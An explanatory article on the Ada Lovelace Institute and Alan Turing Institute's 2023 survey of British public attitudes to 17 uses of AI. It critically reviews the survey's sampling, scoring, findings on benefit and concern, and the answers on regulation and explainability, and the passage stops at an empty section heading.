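# "How do people feel about AI?": the 2023 survey of British attitudes by the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute

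## How the survey was designed and carried out in 2022

The Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute published *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), a report on a survey of public attitudes to artificial intelligence in Britain. In November and December 2022, 4,010 adults in England, Scotland and Wales gave their views on 17 uses of AI, such as predicting cancer risk from a scan or screening job applications, and on how AI should be governed. A majority rated 11 of the 17 uses as beneficial, although people often had specific worries even about the uses they liked best. When asked what would make them more comfortable with AI, 62% chose laws and regulations.

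The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust, set up the Ada Lovelace Institute and funds its research on how data and AI affect society. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, co-wrote the report and helped fund the survey. Its grant was joint with the Arts and Humanities Research Council, a public research funder. Kantar, a market research company, helped to design the questionnaire and collected the answers. The results came out on 6 June 2023 alongside the Ada Lovelace Institute's press release, *Majority of British public support ‘laws and regulations’* (2023), which credits methodologists at the London School of Economics with substantial input.

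### Why the institutes asked about specific uses

Researchers had been asking the British public about AI for some years, but mostly about "AI" in general, and few people feel sure what the term covers. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2022), a government tracker survey, found that 89% of UK adults had heard of AI but only 10% said they could explain it in detail, down from 13% the year before. (The 2023 report gives the 13% as the figure for 2022.) Similarly, 12% said they knew a lot about AI in a survey that summer by the business department of the time (BEIS, 2022).

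The answers to general questions about AI are hard to interpret. When the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation asked people to rate AI's likely impact on society from 0 to 10, 58% chose a number between 4 and 7. Some of them had presumably weighed good against bad, while others had no view. The Centre attributed part of this clustering in the middle to lack of knowledge.

Concrete examples give people more to base their answers on. Ipsos MORI interviewed 978 people at home in early 2016 for *Public views of Machine Learning* (2017), a study for the Royal Society. Those interviewed were much more likely to have heard of at least one application of machine learning than of the term. BEIS had also asked about applications, but only five, and on a single scale from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose". Between 23% and 35% of people chose the midpoint, depending on the application. They could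 have seen both great promise and great danger, or not cared much.

The two institutes therefore widened the list to 17 uses, including some that people may not think of as AI, such as targeted advertising, and asked about benefits and concerns separately. They also wanted large-scale evidence, which few earlier surveys had collected, on how people would like AI to be regulated and how explainable they think its decisions should be.

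### Who took part

The respondents came from Kantar's Public Voice panel, a standing pool of survey participants. It is a random probability panel, which means that Kantar recruits members by random selection and doesn't accept volunteers. According to Pew Research Center's *Freedom, Elections, Voice* (2021), which drew on the same panel, some members join after an interviewer visits their home, and others after a letter invites them to fill in a questionnaire online or on paper.

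In late 2022 the panel had 24,673 active adult members in Great Britain. Kantar sorted them by sex and age group, education and region, then drew a systematic random sample from the sorted list so that each group received roughly the right share of invitations. The survey went to 500 members in a trial launch, then to others in the main launch, and finally to reserve members. Most respondents answered online, and another 252 answered by telephone because they did not use the internet or preferred the phone.

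Random selection prevents people from volunteering themselves for a survey, but many of those selected don't respond. In Pew Research Center's 2021 survey, 61% of the invited panel members responded. The response rate was 5.1% after counting everyone who had dropped out at an earlier stage, including those who never joined the panel. *Comparing face-to-face & online recruitment approaches* (Jessop and Williams, 2021) reports that 36% of eligible adults took the Kantar panel's recruitment survey when an interviewer visited, compared with an estimated 7% of those who got a letter. Across the two British panels studied, people who joined by letter tended to be better off and use the internet more regularly than people who joined face to face. Standard weighting reduced such differences but didn't remove them.

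Kantar weights the postal recruits to resemble the face-to-face recruits in behaviour and attitudes as well as demographics. According to Jessop and Williams, this cut the median gap between the two groups' answers from 2.2 to 1.3 percentage points. The sample may well still over-represent people who are confident with digital technology, which would matter because respondents who were comfortable with technology took a more favourable view of all 17 uses of AI.

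Weighting means counting some answers more and others less, so that the sample matches the known make-up of the population. The first survey had 283 respondents with no qualifications, and the weights made them count as 443, or about 1.6 people each. The 1,562 graduates counted as 1,407, or about 0.9 each. The dataset is public, and *Attitudes to AI*, a short note from the Data resources training network, tells users of the data to apply the weights in every analysis.

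### What respondents saw

Respondents first read a definition of AI as the use of computers and digital technology for "complex tasks commonly thought to require intelligence". Under this definition, AI systems typically analyse large amounts of data to achieve specific goals, sometimes without human direction. Respondents then answered some questions about new technology in general and their own computer skills, followed by questions about the specific uses of AI, each with a short description.

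The Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute asked each person about nine of the 17 AI uses so that the questionnaire would take 20 minutes on average.

| Group | Uses of AI | What each respondent saw |
|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition | Unlocking a phone; border control; policing and surveillance | Unlocking a phone, and one of the other two |
| Assessing eligibility | Welfare benefits; job applications | One |
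| Assessing risk | Cancer, from a scan; loan repayment | One |
| Targeted online advertising | Consumer products; political parties | One |
| Virtual assistants | Smart speakers; healthcare assistants | One |
| Robotics | Vacuum cleaners; care assistants; driverless cars; autonomous weapons | A vacuum cleaner or a care assistant, and a driverless car or a weapon |
| Simulations | Climate change research; virtual reality for education | One |

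All 4,010 people answered about unlocking a phone, while about 2,000 (between 1,974 and 2,036) answered about each of the other uses. Because the sample was split, no respondent rated both cancer scans and loan decisions, or both driverless cars and autonomous weapons. Comparing two such uses means comparing answers from different halves of the sample.

For each use, respondents said whether they had heard of it, how beneficial they thought it would be and how concerned they were about it. They also reported any personal experience of it, except for four uses, such as autonomous weapons, that few people could have experienced. They could then select several specific benefits from one list and several specific concerns from another. The questionnaire ended with three general questions on governance, regulation and explainability.

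### How precise the percentages are

A different random draw of people would have given slightly different percentages. For a simple random sample, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the share who gave an answer, written as a decimal, and n is the number of people who answered. The margin is widest when opinion divides evenly, at p = 0.5. With 2,000 answers the formula gives 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 2,000) = 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points either way. With 4,010 answers it gives 1.5 points.

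Both figures are too small, because counting some people's answers more than others widens the margin of error, as a smaller sample would. Pew Research Center published a margin of 3 points for its 2,097 answers from the same panel, where the simple formula gives 2.1. If the 2022 weights had a similar effect, the margin was about 3 points for most uses and about 2 for the questions that everyone answered. A gap between two halves of the sample would then have to be around 4 points, or somewhat less for percentages near 0 or 100, for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Small differences in the ranking of the 17 uses are therefore weak evidence of real differences in opinion.

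Estimates for subgroups are even less precise. The sample included 341 people aged 18 to 24, so the margin of error for this group is 5 percentage points on the general questions, before accounting for weighting. It is closer to 8 points on questions about a use of AI that only half of them saw.

### The net benefit score

To put all 17 uses on one scale, the institutes turned the answers into numbers. "Very beneficial" counted as 3, "fairly" as 2, "not very" as 1 and "not at all" as 0. Concern ran from 3 for "very concerned" down to 0 in the same way. The net benefit score is the benefit rating minus the concern rating, averaged over respondents. (An appendix to the report words the subtraction the wrong way round, but its reading of the signs is right: a positive score means that benefit outweighs concern.)

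Each respondent's score for a use of AI was their benefit rating minus their concern rating, so scores could range from −3 to 3. For example, suppose four people rated the use of AI to predict cancer risk. One who found it very beneficial and was not very concerned would score 3 − 1 = 2. One who found it fairly beneficial and was somewhat concerned would score 2 − 2 = 0. One who saw little benefit and was very concerned would score 1 − 3 = −2, and one who found it very beneficial and was not at all concerned would score 3 − 0 = 3. Their average would be (2 + 0 − 2 + 3) ÷ 4 = 0.75. The published averages lie between −0.73 and 1.58.

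The score is useful for ranking, but it loses much of the information that the two separate questions collected. A person who finds a use very beneficial and is also very concerned scores 0 (3 − 3), as does a person who sees no benefit and has no concern (0 − 0). The first might want the technology under strict rules, while the second might not mind whether it exists. Averages are also ambiguous, because a public split between enthusiasts and opponents can have the same average as a public in which everyone is ambivalent. The Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute describe two uses with averages close to zero, virtual healthcare assistants and welfare eligibility, as "more divisive", but establishing that would require knowing how widely the individual scores spread.

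The score excludes anyone who answered "don't know" to either question, so the average for a little-known use reflects only the views of people who felt able to judge it.

The institutes' regression analysis uses the same score as its outcome and relates it to ten characteristics, such as age, education and awareness of the technology. Across the 17 uses, this gives nearly 170 estimates, each tested at the 5% level. About eight would look significant by chance even if none of the characteristics mattered, so an isolated finding for one group and one use deserves some caution and is much less reliable than a pattern that recurs across many uses.

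### What the sample and the descriptions leave out

The survey did not cover Northern Ireland, so its results apply to Great Britain, not the whole UK. Only 90 respondents were Black, and for most uses about half of those would have given a rating. With 45 answers, the simple margin of error is around 15 points. The institutes sensibly published no comparisons between ethnic groups, so the first survey does not show whether Black or Asian people in Britain see, for instance, facial recognition by the police differently from the white majority. Modhvadia, who worked on both surveys at the Ada Lovelace Institute, concedes in slides also titled *How do people feel about AI?* that minority views were lost in the national sample and that the split questionnaire made this worse. The second survey dropped the split and added respondents from under-represented groups.

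The telephone interviews reached some people who are not online. The Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute acknowledge that they may still have missed people who are truly cut off from digital life, have little free time, or would have needed extra help to take part.

The descriptions of the AI uses probably influenced some answers. Only 19% of people had heard of AI that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits, so most of those who rated it were reacting largely to a paragraph they had just read. Some descriptions mention a safeguard, such as a border officer who deals with travellers the automatic gate cannot verify, or a human carer who is on call when a robot helps a patient. Other wording could make people view a technology less favourably. For example, respondents read that many employers who use AI screening look only at the applications the computer has marked as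 a match. These statements may all be fair, but without alternative wordings to compare, we cannot tell how much they affected the answers. Leaving the descriptions out would have been worse, since each person would then have rated whatever "AI" happened to bring to mind.

Some uses of AI were still broad even with a description. Views on autonomous weapons, for example, might depend on whose army has them and whether they are for attack or defence, but respondents had no way to say so. The governance questions were about AI as a whole, an approach the institutes had set out to avoid elsewhere in the survey.

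### Two weeks before ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks after fieldwork began. The chatbot runs on a large language model, an AI system trained on text to answer questions and write. ChatGPT soon dominated news about AI, but some people must have filled in the questionnaire after its release and before most of that coverage. None of the 17 uses of AI in the survey was a general-purpose chatbot. The closest were smart speakers and online assistants for health queries.

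By June 2023, when the results came out, public discussion had shifted to a technology that the survey had not covered. Tarran (2023), in *How do people feel about AI?*, an article on a Royal Statistical Society website, suggested that this timing could make the figures useful as a baseline for measuring any later shift in attitudes. The institutes later used them this way in a second survey, which covered six of the same uses of AI in late 2024. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025) reports the results.

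## What people said about 17 uses of AI

Awareness of the 17 uses of AI varied widely in the first survey. Of the people surveyed, 93% had heard of facial recognition for unlocking a phone and 92% had heard of driverless cars, but only 19% had heard of AI that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits. About a third had heard of AI that predicts cancer risk from a scan (34%), screens job applications (35%) or estimates whether someone will repay a loan (35%). The less familiar uses tend to be ones where an organisation makes a decision about someone who doesn't see it being made.

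Respondents aged 75 and over had heard of fewer everyday uses. Among them, 69% knew about phone unlocking, compared with 95% of younger people, and 68% knew about targeted adverts for consumer products, compared with 89%.

The Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute also asked people about their personal experience of 13 of the uses. Most reported some experience of targeted consumer advertising (81%), smart speakers (64%), phone unlocking (62%) and facial recognition at borders (59%). Few reported experience of cancer prediction (8%), welfare assessment (11%) or police facial recognition (12%). The low figures are not very reliable, because people often can't tell whether software has assessed their claim or a camera has matched their face. For this reason, in the second survey the Ada Lovelace Institute asked about experience of chatbots only.

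### Benefit and concern

More than half of respondents thought 11 of the 17 uses would be very or somewhat beneficial. More than half were very or somewhat concerned about six: driverless cars, autonomous weapons, targeted advertising for products, targeted advertising for political parties, job screening and virtual healthcare assistants. Virtual healthcare assistants are in both groups, and welfare assessment is in neither.

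The net benefit score is each person's benefit rating minus their concern rating. By this measure, benefit outweighed concern for ten uses, and the reverse was true for five. The other two uses, welfare assessment and virtual healthcare assistants, were almost exactly balanced, at 0.04 each. The table covers nine of the 17 uses. Its benefit and concern columns add the "very" and "somewhat" percentages from the published charts, so some figures may be off by a percentage point because of rounding.

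| Use of AI | Had heard of it | Saw benefit | Were concerned | Net benefit score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer risk from a scan | 34% | 88% | 25% | 1.58 |
| Facial recognition for policing | 80% | 86% | 34% | 1.23 |
| Unlocking a phone by face | 93% | 79% | 31% | 0.94 |
| Loan repayment risk | 35% | 57% | 41% | 0.32 |
| Welfare eligibility | 19% | 46% | 44% | 0.04 |
| Autonomous weapons | 58% | 43% | 71% | −0.43 |
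| Targeted consumer advertising | 87% | 43% | 61% | −0.44 |
| Job applications | 35% | 36% | 58% | −0.47 |
| Driverless cars | 92% | 47% | 72% | −0.52 |

Familiarity does not explain this ranking. Two-thirds of people had not heard of cancer prediction, the use they rated highest. Almost everyone had heard of driverless cars, which they rated second lowest, above only targeted political advertising (−0.73).

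Two uses can also have similar scores but different percentages, because the score reflects how strongly people felt as well as whether their view was positive or negative. Autonomous weapons and consumer advertising have practically the same score, although the share of people concerned was 10 percentage points higher for the weapons.

Many people saw benefit in a use of AI and were also concerned about it. For police facial recognition, 86% saw benefit and 34% were concerned. Those add up to 120%, so at least 20% of respondents said both. The same calculation gives at least 19% for driverless cars. An ambivalent person can answer both questions firmly, so the institutes were wrong to take the small share of "don't know" answers about concern as a sign of little ambivalence.

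*Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) found even more overlap between enthusiasm and worry about chatbots. Of its respondents, 77% agreed that they felt enthusiastic about the possible benefits and 70% that they felt worried about the potential risks, so at least 47% agreed with both. Their average rating on a scale from 0 (more harms) to 100 (more benefits) was 56.7, which on its own would look like mild approval.

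The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation later ran a choice experiment, in which people choose between described options. The use of AI affected their choices more than the stated risks or benefits did. People favoured cancer detection, as in the first survey, but disliked the scoring of loan applicants, which had a mildly positive net score in that survey. The two results are compatible because people can find a use acceptable when they rate it alone and still choose a more attractive one over it.

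### The reasons people ticked

**Cancer risk.** People most often ticked earlier detection as a benefit (82%), followed by less human error (53%) and greater accuracy than a doctor (42%). The most common concern was that doctors would rely too heavily on the technology rather than their own judgement (56%), and 47% thought it would be hard to know who was responsible for a mistake. Only 19% expected the technology to be less accurate than a doctor, so people seem to have worried more about how doctors would use it than about how well it would work.

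These answers also give some reason to be cautious about the tick-lists. Only about 25% of people had said they were concerned about this use, yet 56% ticked overreliance and 10% ticked "none of these". Although the question asked for respondents' own concerns, many must have ticked drawbacks that did not trouble them much. The percentages show which problems people recognised on a list, but not how much each one mattered to them.

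**Police facial recognition.** Most people expected it to identify wanted criminals and missing persons faster (77%) and more accurately than police officers (55%). But 54% feared that mistakes would lead to false accusations, 48% that it would be difficult to know who was responsible, and 46% that the police would rely on it too much.

Far fewer people, 15%, ticked the statement that the technology would be *more likely than the police* to discriminate. Another 41% ticked the statement that it would be less likely to. The institutes concluded that very few people saw discrimination as a concern, but someone who thought that the software and the police were equally biased would have had no reason to tick the first statement. The institutes saw signs that Black people, students and people without formal qualifications might worry more about discrimination, but the groups were too small to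 establish this.

The 86% who saw a benefit also didn't necessarily support police use of facial recognition. An earlier survey for the Ada Lovelace Institute asked about support directly. According to the Nuffield Foundation's *British public want restrictions on the use of facial recognition technology*, 49% supported its use in day-to-day policing, assuming appropriate safeguards. The two surveys differ in date and wording, so the gap between 49% and 86% can't be attributed solely to asking about support instead of benefit.

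**Job applications.** Respondents feared that employers would rely too heavily on the technology (64%), that it would be less able to consider individual circumstances (61%), and that its decisions would be harder to understand (52%). The benefit they chose most often was faster review of applications by employers and recruiters (49%), which is of limited value to applicants. Only 13% thought the technology would be more accurate than a recruiter.

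More people expected AI to discriminate less than recruiters (41%) than expected it to discriminate more (19%), so bias was not the main objection to job screening. The balance was similar for loans and welfare. People had much the same concerns about loan assessment as about job screening: 52% worried that the software would not account for individual circumstances, and 51% that people would rely on it too much. But loan assessment's net score was 0.79 points higher. The survey's wording may explain some of this difference, since it described employers reading only the applications a computer had approved, whereas the loan software only gave the bank a prediction.

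**Welfare eligibility.** Opinion on using AI to assess welfare eligibility was evenly balanced, though four in five people had not heard of this use. The benefits people chose most often were speed (43%), less human error (38%) and less discrimination than from welfare officers (37%). The most common concern was again that AI would not take proper account of individual circumstances (55%), followed by overreliance on the technology and unclear responsibility for mistakes (47% each). When asked about benefits, 14% answered "don't know", compared with 4% for police facial recognition. Because so few people know about this use, opinion could easily change once they hear of a good or bad example.

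Driverless cars worried 72% of respondents and autonomous weapons worried 71%, more than any other use. Respondents were split on whether these uses would reduce harm. For driverless cars, 32% expected fewer accidents than with human drivers and 36% expected more. For autonomous weapons, 36% thought fewer civilians would be harmed or killed and 33% thought more would. Yet 63% agreed that driverless cars would make travel easier for disabled people and others who have difficulty driving.

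### How age, education and awareness mattered

To find out which kinds of people were more positive, the institutes used linear regression, a method that estimates how an outcome varies with one characteristic while holding others constant. In simplified form, the model for each use of AI was:

net benefit = b₀ + b₁ × (aged 65 or over) + b₂ × (male) + b₃ × (has a degree) + … + error

A yes-or-no characteristic is coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no. If b₃ were −0.2, graduates would score 0.2 points lower on average than non-graduates who were alike on the model's other characteristics. Besides age, sex and education, the model included social class, awareness of the AI use, experience of it, interest in technology, feeling informed about technology, digital literacy and comfort with technology.

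People aged 65 and over gave higher net scores than younger people to cancer prediction, climate simulations, autonomous weapons and all three kinds of facial recognition. They gave lower scores to job screening, driverless cars and both kinds of targeted advertising. Age made no significant difference for the other seven uses.

Graduates gave most uses lower net scores than non-graduates did, although several of the differences were not significant. They were more positive about autonomous weapons. People who felt well informed about technology were also less favourable towards facial recognition and targeted consumer advertising.

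The social class variable compares two sets of occupational classes that exclude students, people who have never worked or are long-term unemployed, and people with no recorded class. Together, these groups make up 752 of the 4,010 respondents. This matters particularly for welfare, because if the models dropped these respondents, as they usually would, they left out many of the people most likely to claim benefits.

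People were more positive about some uses of AI if they had heard of them: cancer prediction, virtual healthcare assistants, robotic care assistants, robotic vacuum cleaners, autonomous weapons and both kinds of simulation. They were more negative about targeted advertising if they had heard of it.

One plausible explanation is that people hear different things about different technologies. Someone who knows about AI in cancer scans has probably come across a hopeful news story. Someone who knows about targeted advertising has probably noticed adverts following them around the internet, and 69% of respondents ticked invasion of privacy as a concern about targeted consumer advertising. But people who like medical technology may also be more inclined to read about it. Comparison is also harder for targeted consumer advertising because at most about 260 respondents hadn't heard of it, and they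 were older than average.

In its regression for the second survey, the Ada Lovelace Institute found that, for six of eight uses of AI, people who were aware of the use tended to approve of it more. The exceptions were police facial recognition and large language models. The questionnaire no longer included targeted advertising, which had been the clearest case of awareness going with concern, so that link has not been tested again.

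### What "comfort with technology" measured

People who were more comfortable with technology gave higher net scores for all 17 uses, and no other characteristic was related to the scores in the same direction every time. Chance can't plausibly explain such consistency, but it is less clear whether the comfort scale measured something different from the attitude it was supposed to predict.

The institutes built the scale from seven questions, each answered on a slider from 1 to 11. They combined the answers using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the answers that captures the most variation among them. A question's loading measures how closely its answers follow that sum. The analysis also produces a second component, which captures the largest remaining pattern.

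| Comfortable end of the slider | Loading on the comfort scale | Loading on the second component |
|---|---|---|
| Likes to try new gadgets | 0.83 | 0.34 |
| New technologies improve quality of life | 0.82 | 0.06 |
| Finds it easy to keep up with new technologies | 0.84 | 0.30 |
| Does not mind online tracking | 0.52 | −0.46 |
| Thinks it important to know how technologies work | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Technologies are changing society at a good pace | 0.76 | −0.42 |
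| Technologies are making society better | 0.72 | −0.46 |

Three of the seven questions ask whether technology improves quality of life, whether it is changing society at a good pace and whether it is making society better. Squaring the loadings gives the share of each question's variation that the scale captures, and these three questions account for 46% of the total. Unsurprisingly, people who think technology makes society better also see more benefit than harm in particular technologies. The question on tracking raises the same problem for targeted advertising, which depends on tracking people online.

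The second component is another reason for doubt, because it separates the questions on tracking, pace and society from those on trying gadgets, keeping up and understanding how things work. The scale therefore seems to mix how comfortable people are with technology with what they think it does to society.

The second survey provides a partial test because its regression included the questions on pace and on making society better separately, without the rest of the scale. Each was associated with higher net scores for all eight uses, so general opinions of technology are enough to produce the uniform pattern. They may not fully explain it, since the second model left out the questions on gadgets and keeping up. A better test would be to remove these opinions from the 2022 scale and rerun the 17 regressions, which is possible with the public dataset.

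The result is still informative if we read "comfort" as general optimism about technology. Average scores vary widely between uses, which supports the institutes' view that the public has no single attitude to AI. But each person also has a general attitude, which is reflected in their ratings of uses as different as vacuum cleaners and weapons.

### Whether concern comes from ignorance

The Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute concluded that nobody should dismiss public concern as just a lack of awareness or understanding, and that raising awareness alone would not necessarily increase trust. Their evidence supports the first point reasonably well, because people who knew more were not always less concerned. Graduates were more critical of most uses, and people who had heard of targeted advertising were more negative about it. People with experience of virtual healthcare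 assistants were more likely to select several concerns, such as inaccurate diagnoses, and several benefits.

None of these measures tests knowledge, however. People can have heard of a technology without understanding it, feel informed when they aren't, or have a degree unrelated to AI. Ignorance could also still explain some concern, since awareness was associated with approval more often than with disapproval. *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a 2025 literature review by Dreksler, Law and colleagues, describes a similarly mixed pattern. People who understand AI better are often more optimistic about it overall but more concerned about certain risks or uses.

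Values may explain part of what looks like an effect of education. NatCen, a British social research organisation, found in 2025 that people with right-wing views were more likely to feel that the benefits of AI outweighed their concerns, across a range of uses. People with authoritarian views were more positive about police facial recognition than those with libertarian views. The 2023 survey's regression did not include political values. If graduates are more libertarian on average, their doubts about facial recognition could reflect their politics more than their knowledge. In the United States, *Trust, experience, and innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) linked concern about AI to trust in science and to whether people favoured precaution or unrestricted innovation. The 2023 regression did not include these factors either.

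The second point, about raising awareness, is a prediction about change, which a survey can't test by interviewing each person once. Researchers would need to interview the same people again after they had learned more, or give information to a random half of respondents and compare the two halves' answers. The second survey used a new sample and didn't include such an experiment.

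## What people said about regulation, and its first use in policy, 2023 to 2024

"How do people feel about AI?", the 2023 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute, asked about regulation for AI as a whole, not for each use. It asked which of seven measures, if any, would make people more comfortable with AI technologies being used, and respondents could choose as many as they liked. The most common choice was laws and regulations, at 62%, which rose to 72% in the Ada Lovelace Institute's second survey. Clear procedures for appealing to a human against an AI decision were second (59%), followed by security of personal information (56%) and clear explanations of how AI works (54%).

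### Comfort and support

The Ada Lovelace Institute's press release presented the 62% in its headline as majority "support" for regulating AI. It gave the actual question further down, but the headline version spread. *Public sees benefits but supports regulation of AI*, an article on the trade news site UKAuthority, opens with the same claim.

As an estimate of support for regulation, 62% could be too high or too low, because being reassured by a law is different from supporting it. Someone who is already comfortable with AI, or who thinks no law would make autonomous weapons acceptable, may favour regulation and still have no reason to tick the box. The question did not include any drawbacks of laws, so a person who found the idea of them reassuring could still oppose them on learning that they would delay a useful medical tool.

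The option also combined two policies by describing laws that "prohibit certain uses of technologies" and "guide the use of all AI technologies". A respondent who wanted to ban autonomous weapons but saw no need for rules on robotic vacuum cleaners had to accept both parts or neither. The 62% therefore does not measure support for bans or for a general AI law on its own.

The option also did not say that the laws had to be new. Some people may have had in mind the kind of laws that already applied to AI in Britain, such as the Data Protection Act 2018 and the Equality Act 2010.

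A March 2023 poll by the polling company Public First gives better evidence that most people wanted a new regulator, because it asked about one directly. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Wride and Ali, 2023) reports that 62% of UK adults supported creating a government agency, similar to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, to regulate new AI models. The two surveys arrived at the same percentage by coincidence. Public First's sample was 2,003 people (Murphy, 2023, *New Polling on Artificial Intelligence (AI)*).

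Most people in every group that Public First examined supported the agency, whatever their age, voting intention or optimism about technology. Only 20% thought it a good idea to ban new research into AI, so respondents were not just agreeing with every proposal. The comparison with a well-known medicines regulator may have made the agency more attractive, and some people might change their minds if they heard what it would cost. But unlike the first survey, Public First's asked whether people wanted a regulator. The press release's headline was probably true, although the first survey's question was weak evidence for it.

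### Who should be responsible for safety

Respondents also chose who should be most responsible for ensuring that AI is used safely. They could pick up to two of seven options, and 41% picked an independent regulator, more than any other option. The institutes' conclusion that the public has a "strong desire" for independent regulation overstates this result, because 59% did not pick the regulator even with two choices.

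The 41% may still understate how many people wanted someone other than the companies to oversee AI, because the list also included the government, international standards bodies and an independent committee with citizen involvement. We can't add up the percentages for these options, because some people chose two of them, but anyone with the public dataset could count how many people chose at least one.

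Answers varied widely by age. Among people aged 18 to 24, 43% chose the companies developing the technology and 25% chose an independent regulator. The two were about level among those aged 25 to 34, at 36% and 34%. In every older group, more people chose the regulator than the companies, peaking at 52% among those aged 65 to 74. Only 17% of people over 55 chose the companies. The estimates for the youngest group are imprecise, but chance is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

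It is less clear whether the younger respondents meant that they trusted companies to regulate themselves or that they wanted companies to answer for any harm they caused. The Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute lean towards the second reading, suggesting that young people may demand more of developers because they have more experience of technology and its risks. The survey did not ask for reasons, so this is a guess, though a reasonable one. Public First also found that a majority of every age group supported the new agency, which counts against the idea that young people opposed regulation.

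### Who builds the system

The institutes asked separately how concerned people were about different organisations producing AI for a public service. In one version of the question, the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays welfare benefits, asks an outside organisation to build a system to assess who is eligible for them. 66% of people were very or somewhat concerned about private companies producing the technology, 51% about another government body, 46% about not-for-profit organisations and 42% about universities or academic researchers.

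The other version was about hospitals that want a system to predict cancer risk from a scan. Concern was lower, but it was again highest for private companies, at 61%, followed by another government body, at 44%.

Far more people were uneasy about a private developer making AI for cancer care than about the use itself, which concerned only about a quarter of respondents. The difference was smaller for welfare, where 44% were already concerned about the use. Some of the increase may be due to the questions, because naming a developer prompts people to think about its motives. The ranking of the four developers is probably more reliable than the exact percentages.

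People were least concerned about universities building the system, but the 42% who were concerned is almost the same as the share concerned about AI for welfare in general. Having academics build it would apparently do little to reassure people who already disliked the idea.

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's 2022 tracker also found distrust of companies. In that survey, 43% of people trusted big technology companies to handle data safely and accountably, and 30% trusted social media companies to do so.

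### Explanation against accuracy

In "How do people feel about AI?", a 2023 survey of British attitudes, the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute told respondents that many AI systems aim to make decisions faster and more accurately than a human could, but that it may not always be possible to explain how a system reached its decision. Respondents then picked the statement closest to their own opinion.

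| Statement, in shortened form | Chose it |
|---|---|
| The most accurate decision matters more than an explanation | 10% |
| Sometimes there should be an explanation, even if the decision is less accurate | 26% |
| There should always be an explanation, even if all decisions are less accurate | 22% |
| Humans should always make the decisions and be able to explain them | 31% |

The remaining 11% or so gave no opinion. People aged 18 to 44 most often chose the second statement, and those aged 45 and over most often chose the fourth.

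The institutes concluded that the British public values explainability over accuracy. They reached a majority for that view only by including the 31% who chose the fourth statement, who rejected decisions by computers altogether. These respondents may have wanted explanations, compassion, or someone to hold responsible, so we can learn little from their answer about how much accuracy they would give up for an explanation from an AI system.

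The conclusion still holds without the fourth statement, but less strongly. Of the 58% who chose one of the other three, about five in six accepted some loss of accuracy. But almost half of the 58% wanted an explanation only "in some circumstances". They could, without contradicting themselves, prefer accuracy for a cancer scan and an explanation for a refused benefit claim. A question about AI as a whole could not show that difference.

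Other research also makes the general conclusion doubtful. *What do the public think about AI?*, a review of public attitudes by Field Reid, Colom and Modhvadia (2023), cites the survey and several other studies for the claim that people want to understand AI decisions even if that makes the decisions somewhat less accurate. One of those studies, by Nussberger and others (2022), is titled *Public Attitudes Value Interpretability but Prioritize Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, which suggests the opposite. The review does acknowledge that this preference depends on the context, including how serious the consequences are and whether an explanation would help someone act on the decision.

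### What the institutes recommended

Based on these answers, the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute recommended that policymakers consider establishing an independent regulatory body for AI. They also wanted people to be able to seek redress when a system fails or makes a mistake. They argued that policymakers and developers should make the less visible uses of AI more transparent, particularly in decisions about benefits, financial support and employment. Finally, they recommended avoiding "one-size-fits-all approaches", because attitudes depend so much on what the technology is for.

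The survey supports the recommendation on redress fairly directly, since 59% said a way to appeal would make them more comfortable. The case for a new regulatory body is weaker, because respondents who chose "an independent regulator" did not say whether it should be new or whether one body should cover all of AI. Some may have been thinking of existing regulators. One body could apply different rules to different uses, but the survey did not ask which uses needed stricter rules. The institutes recognised this gap and called for research on attitudes to regulating specific technologies.

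### The government's approach in March 2023

The government had chosen a different approach before the results came out. In March 2023 it proposed five principles for AI in a white paper. Existing regulators would interpret them for their own sectors, with some central support, and the principles would not be set in law at first.

The survey could not have influenced the white paper, which appeared more than two months before the results. Ministers also had their own evidence on public opinion, so officials had little need for an outside survey. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (2023) ran focus groups and a poll of 4,120 adults across Britain on what people expected from AI governance, and said this research had helped to inform the white paper. When it later published the third wave of its tracker survey, the Centre said the tracker would continue to "underpin" the government's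 approach to AI and data.

It is hard to say whether the public would have objected to the white paper. Leaving the details to sector regulators fits the finding that people judge each use of AI differently, and those regulators could count as independent. But most people would not take "laws and regulations" to mean principles without legal force. Public First's poll is harder to reconcile with the government's approach, because most respondents wanted a new agency. Its tables are dated 30 March 2023, the day after the Centre's research came out.

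### The AI Safety Summit

The Ada Lovelace Institute published the review by Field Reid and colleagues on 26 October 2023 to inform policymakers during and after the UK's AI Safety Summit in November. At the summit, governments, companies and researchers discussed the risks of "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The review covers about 30 studies, 14 of them representative surveys.

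The reviewers cited the first survey often, on the benefits and concerns people saw in particular uses of AI, the popularity of an independent regulator, distrust of private developers, and appeals. They were careful about the 41%, writing only that more people chose an independent regulator than any other body. They were less careful in writing that the survey found explainability important *because* it helped with accountability and individual circumstances. The survey asked people which statement they agreed with, but not why.

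The review also makes little use of the 62%, citing it only as context for the 59% who wanted a way to appeal. For the claim that the public demands regulation of data and AI, Field Reid and colleagues cite four other works, three of them by the Institute. One is the Citizens' Biometrics Council, in which members of the public examined technologies such as facial recognition in depth. They asked for an independent body and for penalties in proportion to the seriousness of a breach. This evidence is much richer than a survey answer because the participants had time to learn about the subject and give reasons, but it comes from far fewer people and concerns only one group of technologies.

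The Institute's use of its own survey does not show that anyone at the summit used it. The survey also had limited relevance to the official agenda, because it had not covered general-purpose chatbots. For opinion on the models behind them, the reviewers had to rely on a small qualitative study by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation.

### Parliament before the 2024 election

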